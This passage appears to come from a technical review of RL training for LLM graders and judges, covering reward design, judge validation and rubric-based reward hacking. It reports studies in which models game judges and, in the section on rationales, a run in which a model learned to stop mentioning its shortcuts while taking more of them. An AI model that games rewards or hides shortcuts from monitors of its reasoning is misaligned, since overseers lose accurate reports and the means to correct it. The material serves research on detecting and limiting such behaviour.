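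The labels may encourage some of this. Kong and colleagues score a proof as correct only if the expert marked no error, fatal or recoverable, so a grader that accepts a sound proof with one harmless slip gets zero. The grader has to learn that experts mark a sign slip but not a skipped routine step, and it is easier to learn to reject both. Since the experts labelled the whole chain of steps, a developer could count only the fatal errors without collecting new labels.

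An essay grader's scores can correlate well with human scores even if it marks too harshly. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found two models whose scores correlated equally well with human scores but differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Subtracting 100 points from every essay's score leaves the correlation unchanged but could cause many students to fail.

How much harshness is acceptable depends on what the grade is for. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) proposes setting the limit in advance:

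$$\text{maximise TNR subject to } 1 - \text{TPR} \leq \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the largest share of valid work that the grader may reject. With $\tau$ at 0.25, the grader trained on the verdict alone fails the limit, even though its balanced F1 is higher than the untrained model's. So does the one trained on the rationale as well. The eight-pass grader meets the limit and has the highest TNR.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a case where a developer would accept a very large $\tau$. Its system searches for a proof until a panel of graders accepts one. Wrongly accepting a proof ends the search with a bad answer, which is worse than the extra searching caused by a wrong rejection. The team tested its graders on 300 proofs, chosen to include many difficult ones that had scored well. The original Nemotron model accepted about a third of the incorrect proofs. After SFT it accepted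 4.5% of them, and requiring eight further approvals from an RL-trained version cut this to 1.1%.

Those percentages imply about 178 incorrect proofs and about 122 correct ones. The panel accepted only 23 of the correct ones, or about 19%. That is far too strict for marking exams but makes sense in a search that allows further attempts. Despite this strictness, the panel also accepted two incorrect proofs, which all three versions of the model gave full marks on every reading.

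A grader can also improve by becoming harsher. After SFT, Xu and colleagues' self-grading model was far too lenient. It approved 98.8% of its correct final answers but caught only 11.4% of the wrong ones. RL with a critique reward raised the share of wrong answers it caught to 42.6%. The model then flagged 21% of its answers as wrong, when about 29% were, so it still had room to become harsher.

### Rewarding the correction instead of the verdict

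The reward can bias a grader towards either kind of mistake, even when the data does not. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics to judge and comment on solutions to maths problems. Another model then revised each solution. In preliminary experiments, the critic's reward depended only on the outcome of the revision.

When the critic earned 1 for any correct revised answer, it seldom turned a right answer wrong, but it didn't get much better at fixing wrong ones. A second reward gave 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. The critic trained on it fixed more answers but was more likely to turn right ones wrong. Under each reward, the critics got better at judging one kind of solution, correct or incorrect, and worse at judging the other.

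The values in the second reward explain the aggression. Suppose an objection always fixes a wrong answer and always spoils a right one. If the critic thinks the answer is wrong with probability $q$, objecting has an expected reward of $q$ and approving has an expected reward of $0.2(1-q)$, so objecting is better whenever $q$ exceeds one sixth. Real objections don't always change the answer, so the true threshold will differ, but the reward still favours criticism on weak evidence.

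Xi and colleagues' solution was to train the critic on its verdicts first. A later stage rewarded successful revisions, but kept a smaller reward for the verdict and a penalty for drifting from the earlier model. These are the results for a 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Critic | Correct verdicts | Correct answers after revision |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 66.5% | 44.2% |
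| RL on revisions only (CTRL, an earlier method) | 69.3% | 46.1% |
| Both stages, verdict reward dropped in the second | 77.7% | 47.3% |
| Both stages, verdict reward kept | 82.8% | 48.6% |

The row without the verdict reward also lacks the drift penalty, so the five-point loss on verdicts has two possible causes. The loss is still a good reason to keep rewarding a skill after the grader has learned it. Giving correct verdicts and writing useful comments don't always compete. When the researchers told the critics which solutions were wrong, the critic trained on verdicts still gave the most useful comments.

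### Reporting many errors, or none

When a grader has narrowed an error to three steps, it can name one of them or all three. If the reward is recall, naming all three always scores at least as high. Kong and colleagues' four-level reward makes naming all three less attractive, but whether it still beats naming one depends on how the meta-verifier classifies the extra claims. If the three steps are equally likely to be the fatal one, naming one scores 1 a third of the time and 0.5 otherwise, for an average of 0.67. Naming all three scores 0.75 if the two false alarms count as limited and 0.5 if they count as numerous.

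The rules can also let a false objection go unpenalised. Once the grader has found the fatal error, its objections to later steps don't count as false alarms merely because the expert didn't mark them, though they still can if the proof's text doesn't support them. This is reasonable because experts weren't required to mark anything after the fatal error. But a grader that correctly rejects step 2 of the student's solution to $x^2 = 3x$ and then adds B's objection to step 3 could get full marks if the meta-verifier doesn't notice that the objection is false.

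Penalising false alarms can push a grader the other way, towards marking nothing. *SOPO* (2026) trains a model to mark passages that a source text doesn't support. The reward is 1 if the text is clean and the model marks nothing, and otherwise the F1 between the marked and the true passages. The model can easily earn the full reward on a clean text by marking nothing, but it usually earns only part of the reward on a faulty one. The threshold $1/(1+m)$ applies here too. If the model's average F1 on faulty texts is $m = 0.4$, it maximises its expected reward by marking something only when it is at least 71% sure that the text is faulty. *SOPO* notes that an earlier method, RL4HS, needed a correction for this kind of imbalance.

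There is little evidence that graders pad their error lists. These calculations show which habits the rewards favour, but none of these experiments measured whether a grader listed more false errors as its location score rose. A developer can check for this by logging the number of reported errors per submission, separately for flawed and error-free work.

### Longer rationales

Graders often write more as RL proceeds. The extra length is not always padding, since checking each step takes more words than giving an overall opinion. The critiques in *RefCritic* (2025) grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500 in one model and from 3,000 to 8,000 in another. The two models scored 68 and 77 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a grader can find the first wrong step, without training on any step labels. Their reward depended on the verdict and on whether the critique helped another model correct its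 answer, so it did not reward length directly.

A judge of reasoning depth can reward a grader for merely appearing to check carefully, as may have happened with ReviewRL's longer reviews. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that when a model scores several qualities in one call, a common impression influences all the scores. Asking for each score in a separate call halved this effect. If a longer rationale raises the scores for depth, clarity and accuracy in one call but only the depth score in separate calls, the gains in clarity and accuracy probably came from the common impression.

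Longer rationales are also less likely to be entirely sound, since each added claim could be wrong. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, a rationale with three claims is entirely correct 86% of the time, and one with ten claims only 60% of the time. A reward based on the weakest claim would discourage adding claims, while one based on the number of points covered would encourage it. This trade-off is still a prediction, as no experiment has isolated it in graders.

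### Safe middle grades

When a grader is unsure, the distance reward favours its median guess. A grader that can't tell how good a piece of work is will therefore tend towards the middle of the scale.

Models already lean this way without any RL. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) collected 5,430 ratings from a language model on a scale from 1 to 5, and 41.9% of them were 3. The ratings were almost unrelated to quality. When the expert's score rose by one point, the model's rose by 0.028 on average. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) tested models on scoring drawings from 0 to 5 for clinical use. GPT-5 gave the top score to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 but to only 22 that deserved a 5, so it did use the top of the scale, but it often gave lower scores to drawings that deserved a 5.

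A distance reward could correct this habit or reinforce it. When the grader can recognise an excellent essay, rollouts that give it a 5 earn more than those that give it a 4, so training should move the grader towards extreme grades. When it can't, the middle grade earns the most, and training should make the habit worse. Average error would fall in both cases. The damage would appear only among the best and worst submissions that the grader finds hard to judge, nearly all of which would get the same mark. Li and Pan describe an essay scorer that drifted towards middle grades, which fits this prediction, but they attribute the drift to a shortage of very good and very bad essays.

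### Rationales that admit less

A reward can also change what a model writes about its work without improving the work. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of earning the reward without doing the task properly. The model was neither a grader nor Gemini 4 Argon. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the run as small and not part of any production model.

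Open discussion of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

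If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. The number it did mention fell from 89 to 80, so the model would have appeared to be getting more honest to someone who monitored the run by reading its reasoning.

The same could happen to a grader whose reward depends on the text of its rationale. Suppose the grader writes "I have not checked step 3" or "answers like this usually get half marks". A judge of reasoning quality would mark down either sentence. The grader can recover the lost reward by checking step 3 or by leaving the sentence out. Leaving it out is easier, and models tend to learn the easier way to earn reward first. The rationale would then score higher, but the grader would reach its grade the same way as before, and a teacher would lose the only warning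 that the grade needed checking.

Developers can still reward rationales. Google's penalty applied to admissions, so a model could avoid it by staying silent. But a grader has to write something to earn a reward for finding the real error and explaining it correctly. Many models also write private reasoning before the rationale that the user reads. A developer can score only the rationale, which keeps the private reasoning more useful for spotting a grader that guesses. Google likewise says it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

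Even that may not keep the text honest. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models trained with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model learned to cheat on their tasks while their written reasoning described solving them properly. One plausible explanation is that the starting model would have written an honest-sounding solution, so the penalty preserved the wording while the reward changed the behaviour. Those models weren't graders either, but many versions of GRPO use the same penalty. A grader could learn to base its grade on an essay's length or polish while still writing about the argument.

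## Testing each component before training

Several of these trade-offs begin with a component that doesn't measure the quality it is meant to measure. Developers can often discover this before training by running the component on gradings that experts have already judged. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) treats the fidelity of feedback as something to evaluate separately from the ability of the model that learns from it. Separate evaluation makes a bad grader easier to diagnose, because its final scores don't show whether the reward or the training was at fault.

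For a component that relies on a judge, the test could go like this:

1. Rule out components that a model could easily fake. The team behind *CEDAR-GRPO* rated possible process scores on how well they suited the training tasks and how easily a model could raise them by changing its style. It rejected counts of self-corrections and of expressions of doubt, since a model can add both without reasoning any better. These ratings were the team's own judgement, with no experiment behind them.
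2. Have experts judge each quality separately on the same gradings: whether the grade is right, where the error is, whether the explanation is true and what it leaves out. One overall rating can't show which component is at fault.
3. Have two experts judge part of the set independently. If they often disagree about depth, no judge can agree closely with both of them, and the definition of depth needs work first.
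4. Run the component and count both kinds of error, the good rationales it marks down and the bad ones it rewards.
5. Add gradings on which the components ought to disagree.

The grade and location components need less testing, because a program compares two grades or two step numbers. Their mistakes come mostly from the expert labels.

### The four gradings as a test set

The gradings of $x^2 = 3x$ can serve as a small test of the depth judge that overrated B. A and C explain the real error, B invents one and D finds none, so an expert would prefer the rationales of A and C to those of B and D. That gives four pairs:

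| Pair | How they differ | Better rationale | Depth scores | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A is short and sound, B is long and false | A | 0.6 and 0.9 | Wrong |
| C and B | Both are long, but only C's error exists | C | 0.8 and 0.9 | Wrong |
| A and D | Both are short, but D misses the error | A | 0.6 and 0.2 | Right |
| C and D | C explains the error, D only praises | C | 0.8 and 0.2 | Right |

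The judge gets both pairs with D right and both pairs with B wrong, so it can recognise an empty rationale but not a false one. The obvious remedy is to give it a reference solution or the expert's notes. Lowering its weight would reduce the effect of the mistake without correcting it.

Two useful cases are missing: a long rationale that only retells the solution, and one that gives the right grade and places the error in step 2 but explains it incorrectly. A developer can produce many such cases by taking good gradings and changing one thing in each.

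Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, similarly altered the submissions themselves. They inserted errors that should cost a known number of marks, such as a logical gap or a misapplied theorem, into correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They also had a language model insert errors in the same way. When experts marked 50 of the model's versions, about 83% of the intended marks were within one point of theirs, so a model can do much of this work if experts check a sample.

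Cases like these matter because a judge with a serious fault can still score well on an ordinary sample. Suppose experts judge 100 rationales and find 90 sound, 5 with invented errors like B's and 5 empty like D's. A judge that rejects only the empty ones agrees with the experts 95% of the time, yet it accepts every invented error. Training on its scores would make such errors more common, and its agreement with the experts would then fall below 95%.

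### Which of a judge's mistakes matter to GRPO

Agreement can mislead for another reason, which is that GRPO uses only the differences between rollouts for the same input. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, took this into account when they chose a judge for training a 4-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs. The judge marks each proof from 0 to 7. For each problem $i$, they subtract the average mark from the mark $r_{ij}$ of each proof $j$, once for the judge and once for the reference marks, and then average the size of the discrepancy over all $n$ proofs:

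$$A_{ij} = r_{ij} - \bar{r}_i, \qquad E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}\left|A_{ij}^{\text{judge}} - A_{ij}^{\text{ref}}\right|$$

A judge that is equally harsh on every proof of a problem has an error of zero. Suppose an expert gives four proofs scores of 3, 3, 4 and 4, and four judges mark the same proofs. The last column gives the advantages after GRPO also divides by the standard deviation.

| Judge | Marks | Average error in marks | $E$ | GRPO advantages |
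|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one mark too harsh | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 1 | 0 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| Right on average, order reversed | 4, 4, 3, 3 | 1 | 1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Right on average, gaps stretched | 2, 2, 5, 5 | 1 | 1 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| Same mark for every proof | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The expert's marks give advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1, the same as the harsh judge's, so the harsh judge does no harm. The reversed judge has the right average and is never more than one mark out, but it would train the model to write worse proofs. The judge that gives every proof a 3 has the lowest average error of the four, but the model would learn nothing from it.

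Qu and colleagues' measure detects the reversed judge, but it gives the stretched judge the same error because it leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division makes stretching harmless when there is only one reward, but in a weighted sum a component with a wider spread has more influence. A developer who normalises each component separately could compare normalised advantages instead.

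A constant shift can also cause problems. Scores can't go below 0, so a harsh judge may give 0 both to proofs that deserve 0 and to proofs that deserve 1. When the reward multiplies its components, a shift can change which rollout gets the higher reward. Suppose one rollout scores 1 for its grade and 0.6 for its rationale, and another scores 0.5 and 1. The products are 0.6 and 0.5. If the rationale judge is 0.3 too harsh on both, the products become 0.3 and 0.35, so the second rollout gets the higher reward.

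Qu and colleagues first compared five prompts for the same small judge, GPT-OSS-20B, on 438 solutions to 22 problems that humans had marked. The error ranged from 1.57 to 1.21, and was lowest when the prompt told the judge to follow the mark scheme strictly. They then compared judges on problems from their training set. The reference marks for these problems came from Gemini 3 Pro, so this test measured agreement with another model. A judge six times as large had an error of 1.16, against 1.19 for the small one. They chose the small judge because it was nearly as accurate and much faster.

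It's hard to say whether an error of 1.21 is good, because Qu and colleagues don't report the error of a judge that gives every proof the same mark. That error would equal the average size of the human advantages, which could be low if most solutions to a problem failed. The test supports the choice of prompt, but it doesn't show how much the model can learn from the judge.

### Judging proofs without a reference solution

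Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, tested how much a judge depends on what it can read. Their dataset, ProofBench, contains 435 proofs by language models, three for each of 145 competition problems, which experts marked from 0 to 7. Where more than one expert marked a proof, the marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. The researchers gave each judge both a reference solution and a mark scheme, one of them, or neither. These are some of the results, with ranking measured by Kendall's tau among the proofs of the same problem:

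| Judge | Reference and mark scheme | Average error | Within one mark | Bias | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | 0.96 | 76.5% | −0.01 | 0.502 |
| o3 | No | 1.68 | 49.5% | +0.92 | 0.435 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 1.36 | 66.4% | +0.73 | 0.429 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 2.84 | 33.5% | +2.58 | 0.102 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.20 | 39.7% | +1.82 | 0.479 |
| GPT-4o | No | 3.00 | 31.9% | +2.61 | 0.208 |

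GPT-4o with the extra material gives a real example of the harmless kind of error. Its marks are further from the experts' than those of o3 without the material, but it ranks the proofs slightly better. Anyone choosing by average error would pick o3, although a model trained with GRPO might learn at least as much from GPT-4o. The difference in ranking is small, though, and the measure is coarse because there are only three proofs per problem.

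Without the material, the o3 judge's bias varies with the quality of the proof. The judge gave weak proofs, those worth 0 to 2, an average of 1.7 marks too many. It gave strong proofs 0.8 marks fewer than the same model did with the material, so the gap between weak and strong proofs shrank by roughly 2.5 marks. Ma and colleagues suggest that without a reference, the judge can't measure how far a proof has got towards a solution. GRPO would widen the gap again, but it would also amplify the judge's random errors.

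Most of the benefit came from the mark scheme. For every judge except o3, the mark scheme alone gave a lower average error than the mark scheme with a reference solution. Qu and colleagues also found that adding a reference slightly increased their judges' errors. A long reference may distract a weaker judge or bias it against proofs that use a different approach.

The results with a mark scheme are somewhat inflated, because the judges used the same schemes as the experts. When Ma and colleagues gave the judges newly generated schemes instead, agreement with the experts fell. They also read 50 solutions that their best system, which combines five o3 readings, often misgraded by at least two marks. When it gave too many marks, the proof typically followed the structure of the mark scheme or used advanced techniques, but its central claims were false. A model in training could learn to produce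 both features, so the constructed test cases should include them.

In another test, which is closer to what happens in training, the judge picks the best of several attempts, and experts' marks measure how good its choices are. Ma and colleagues did this with 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. The best possible choices would have averaged 4.62 marks. The five-reading system's choices averaged 4.14, while those of a judge that only accepted or rejected each proof averaged 2.48. The accept-or-reject judge can't rank the proofs it accepts, so its choice among them is close to a guess.

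### The olympiad-grading study

These judges date from 2024 and 2025. Ospanov and colleagues tested newer ones on their solutions with inserted errors. Two experts agreed with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76, although they gave the same mark to only 58% of the 48 solutions. Every model stayed below 0.70, a common minimum for automatic scoring in education, when given a reference solution and mark scheme. The best model reached 0.53 without them.

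The direction of the bias was often the reverse of what Ma and colleagues found. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in its non-thinking mode marked the solutions 2.5 points too low on average without the extra material and 2.1 points too high with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also went from marking too low to marking too high. This may be because the team made each solution by damaging a few passages of a correct one. The result closely resembles the reference, and a judge that doesn't check closely could mistake the resemblance for correctness. A weak proof that a model wrote from scratch looks quite different, so developers should measure a judge's bias on the kind of work it will mark in training.

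The judges GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B agreed better with the experts when they weren't given the extra material. Ospanov and colleagues report that such smaller models often couldn't follow the reference solution and invented content instead. For GPT-5-mini, the mean kappa over repeated readings was 0.42 with the material and 0.46 without it. For Qwen3-8B, it was 0.08 with the material and 0.18 without it. With 48 solutions to six problems, GPT-5-mini's difference of 0.04 could easily be chance. Qwen3-8B is close to useless either way, which a developer would want to know before choosing it to save money.

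### Asking a judge or matching with an expert

Judges of rationales can do even worse. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied models that choose the better of two answers and write a critique explaining why. They hand-labelled 49 critiques as correct or incorrect, then compared ways of predicting the labels. One was to ask a language model directly whether the critique was correct. Another was to have the model extract the points from the critique and from a human critique of the same answers, then compute the F1 between the two sets of points, once with all the points and once with only the core ones, leaving out nitpicks. The table shows how many of the 49 labels each method predicted correctly.

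| Model | Asked directly | All points matched | Core points matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 | 42 | 45 |
| GPT-5-mini | 24 | 38 | 42 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13 | 37 | 36 |

When asked directly, GPT-5-mini did no better than chance and GPT-4o-mini did much worse. Random guessing would get about half right, so GPT-4o-mini must have strongly favoured one answer. Perhaps it approved nearly every critique and most of them were flawed. If it approved all 49, then 36 were flawed, and a judge that rejected everything would have tied with Gemini. The main results give only accuracy, so we can't tell whether this happened. Separate counts of flawed critiques approved and sound critiques rejected would have settled it.

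Matching has an unfair advantage here because the model is given a human critique of the two answers. Its main drawback is that someone has to write such a critique for every training example. DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier works without an expert's analysis, but it was first trained on expert ratings, so these results for untrained judges may not apply to it.

Gemini with the recall of all points was the most accurate method, at 46 out of 49. Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5-mini with the F1 of core points instead, because it was cheaper and because they found that recall tended to lead to reward hacking in training. This couldn't have shown up in the 49 critiques, because none of them came from a model trained with recall as its reward.

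They also used Gemini and core points to estimate how often a right verdict came with a flawed critique. The critique was flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter judge. Gradings like B are evidently common in this task, where a model that guesses is right half the time.

### Removing one component and retraining

Even an accurate component may add nothing to the others. A leave-one-out test checks this by removing one component, retraining the model and comparing the results. It takes several training runs, so developers usually do it on a small model before training a large one.

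*CEDAR-GRPO* reports such a test of its three-part reward for inferring explanations, which is a reasoning task and not grading. These are the average accuracies on 11 held-out tasks, with and without the scores for covering the evidence and for reasoning in the right direction:

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 49.9 | 50.6 |
| Without direction | 50.3 | 51.1 |
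| Without coverage | 50.2 | 50.7 |
| All three | 52.1 | 54.1 |

On the smaller model, removing the direction score lowers performance by 1.8 points, and removing the coverage score lowers it by 1.9. Removing both lowers it by only 2.2 points, less than the 3.7-point sum of the separate drops, so each score seems to help mainly when the other is present. A developer who had added them one at a time to correctness would have seen gains of about half a point or less, small enough to be chance, and might have dropped both.

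Removing either process score also shifts the reward toward the answer, because correctness then makes up half of the reward instead of a third. The process scores may also have helped for a reason unrelated to what they measure. Each group had only four rollouts, and when all four were right or all four were wrong, correctness gave no signal, so all of it came from the process scores.

Wang and colleagues ran a comparable test on a real grader, a 7-billion-parameter judge whose reward includes a bonus for a good critique when its verdict is right. Without the bonus, its accuracy fell on all seven test sets, by between 0.4 and 3.2 points. The paper's printed averages differ by 3.2 points, but the full judge's seven scores average 63.4, not the printed 64.8, so the average loss is about 1.9 points. Giving the bonus even after a wrong verdict lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points, which mildly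 supports limiting it to correct verdicts.

A leave-one-out test can show that a component helps this model, with this data and these other components, but not that it measures the quality it is meant to measure. A coverage score, for example, might help only by making the model write more. One way to check would be to train with the component's scores shuffled among the rollouts for each input. If the shuffled scores helped as much as the real ones, the gain would not depend on what the component measured.

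## Detecting and limiting reward hacking during training

A component can pass its tests on existing gradings and still fail later, because training finds and reinforces outputs that the component overrates. Suppose one rationale in 100 has a feature that the judge wrongly rewards, such as B's long objection to a correct step. A test on 50 rationales has a 60% chance of containing no such case. A single training step with 128 submissions and 16 rollouts each produces 2,048 rationales, about 20 of them with the feature. If one of these is the only rollout in its group to earn the reward, GRPO reinforces it strongly. The feature then becomes more common, and the judge's accuracy measured before training no longer applies to what the model writes.

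Most of the evidence on this comes from models that answer medical and science questions, with a language model checking each answer against a rubric. It is relevant to graders when a model scores their rationales, because checking whether a rationale explains the error is much like checking whether an answer mentions side effects.

### The training judge against a panel

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical questions and, separately, on science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the training judge marked as met. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini (weak) or GPT-OSS-120B (strong). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers against the same rubrics for evaluation only,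 so any gap between the two scores came from the judges.

To track the gap, they looked at the criteria for which the model had just started to get credit. The exploitation rate at checkpoint $t$ is the weighted share of these that the whole panel rejects:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, n_c\, r_c}{\sum_c w_c\, n_c}$$

Both sums run over every criterion $c$ of every question, and $w_c$ is the criterion's weight. The term $n_c$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but did not at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, and $r_c$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the model gains credit on ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40%. The measure is deliberately conservative, because criteria on which the panel disagrees don't count as rejected.

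| Domain | Training judge | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Models of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points in medicine, so using a larger model did not prevent the problem. Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed near that score.

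The increase in the exploitation rate is more informative than its level. Criteria whose verdicts change back and forth between checkpoints are counted repeatedly, and a judge is probably wrong about these more often than about criteria it always credits. That may be why the rate in medicine started at 39%, although GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10% of all criteria before training. These changing verdicts alone wouldn't make the rate climb to 65%.

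The panel can also be wrong. On answers that human experts had marked, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as each panel member did, with macro-F1 scores around 80 for all of them. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The panel rejected 15–28% of new credits when the strong judge was used, and some of those rejections may therefore be mistakes. A gap of only four to six points on a fixed set of answers went with very different behaviour in training.

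### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model describe why the judge was wrong in each of 53,447 cases, then grouped the descriptions. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion required several things and the judge accepted an answer with only some of them. In 34.6%, it treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a general match in topic instead of the specific claim.

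All three could easily happen with a rationale for the student's solution to $x^2 = 3x$. Suppose the criterion is "names step 2 and explains that dividing by $x$ loses the solution $x = 0$".

| Failure | Rationale that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|
| Accepts part of the criterion | "The first error is in step 2." |
| Fills in what is missing | "Be careful when dividing in step 2." |
| Matches too loosely | "Step 2 breaks a rule of algebra, so the answer is incomplete." |

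The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. This suggests that splitting compound criteria into separate items would help whichever judge is used. It wouldn't help with the other two kinds of mistake.

### A warning sign without an outside judge

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the self-internalisation gap, which uses only the model in training. They show the model the rubric, let it write ten answers to each question, and compute how likely the model finds those answers with and without the rubric in its prompt:

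$$\Delta^{(t)} = \text{mean}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o) - \ell^{\text{cond}}(o)\right]$$

For each answer $o$, $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ is the average log-probability per token with the rubric visible, and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ is the average without it. If these are −0.7 and −0.9, the gap $\ell^{\text{prompt}} - \ell^{\text{cond}}$ is −0.2. A gap close to zero means the model has learned to write without the rubric much as it would with it. Once the gap stops shrinking, training has probably stopped teaching the model what the rubric asks for.

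Across the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two measures that both improve through most of a run will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run, whereas the training reward peaked at or near the end. In the medical runs with the weak judge, at three model sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have given a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for stopping at the training reward's peak. These losses are small because the panel's score mostly levelled off instead of collapsing. The fall on HealthBench was larger, about 5% of the peak.

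In one check on this measure, the untrained medical model was given the rubric and scored 0.75 with the panel, higher than the trained model ever scored without it. Where every submission shares the same rubric, a developer could therefore put it in the grader's prompt. This doesn't work for criteria that reveal where a particular submission goes wrong.

### When the rubric is the problem

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge against the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without one.

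The judges also scored both models from 1 to 7 on several qualities without the rubric.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The rubrics help to explain this. About 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was on avoiding faults or on claims the judge had to check for truth. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for the second. Answers became about 2.8 times as long and contained more claims, including more false ones.

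Compared with the weak judge, the strong judge roughly halved the overall decline in medicine and cut it by about four fifths in science, but did not eliminate it. The size of the decline may depend on the judging instructions. In the comparison without a rubric, the judges were instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to rank a short, accurate answer above a long list with several mistakes. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalises what the training had encouraged. The experiment also doesn't establish that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline. Changing the weights and retraining would test that.

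Rubrics for rationales can easily have the same imbalance, because criteria such as "identifies the first error" and "comments on every step" are much easier to write than a list of all the false things a grader might say. Adding a few criteria against specific fabrications helps only with those someone has thought of. In principle, a score that checks each claim, such as the weakest-claim rule of Sun and colleagues, covers the rest.

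### Hiding criteria at random

A model may exploit a criterion that is always in the reward, so one remedy is to include each criterion only some of the time. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step, keeping at least three. It scores all the rollouts for a question on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO would otherwise compare answers scored on different ones. The judge still scores every criterion in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

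The effect on the advantages is easiest to see before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Let $u$ be a rollout's lead over its group's average under the full rubric, and $\delta_k$ its lead on criterion $k$ alone. If each criterion is dropped independently with probability $f$, the lead has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\,u, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Suppose $f$ is 0.5 and two rollouts each lead by 2 points. The first rollout's lead comes entirely from one criterion with a weight of 4, while the second leads by half a point on each of four criteria with a weight of 1. With dropout, both leads average 1 point, but the first is 2 points half the time and zero otherwise, so its standard deviation is 1, compared with 0.5 for the second. Learning a trick that satisfies one criterion is therefore noisier than learning to write a better answer. Yang and colleagues offer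 this as intuition, not as a proven mechanism. The trick still raises the reward on average, so dropout should slow the hacking without stopping it.

That is what happened. They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score answers on other test sets. These are Claude's scores for the largest model:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best score | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
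|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

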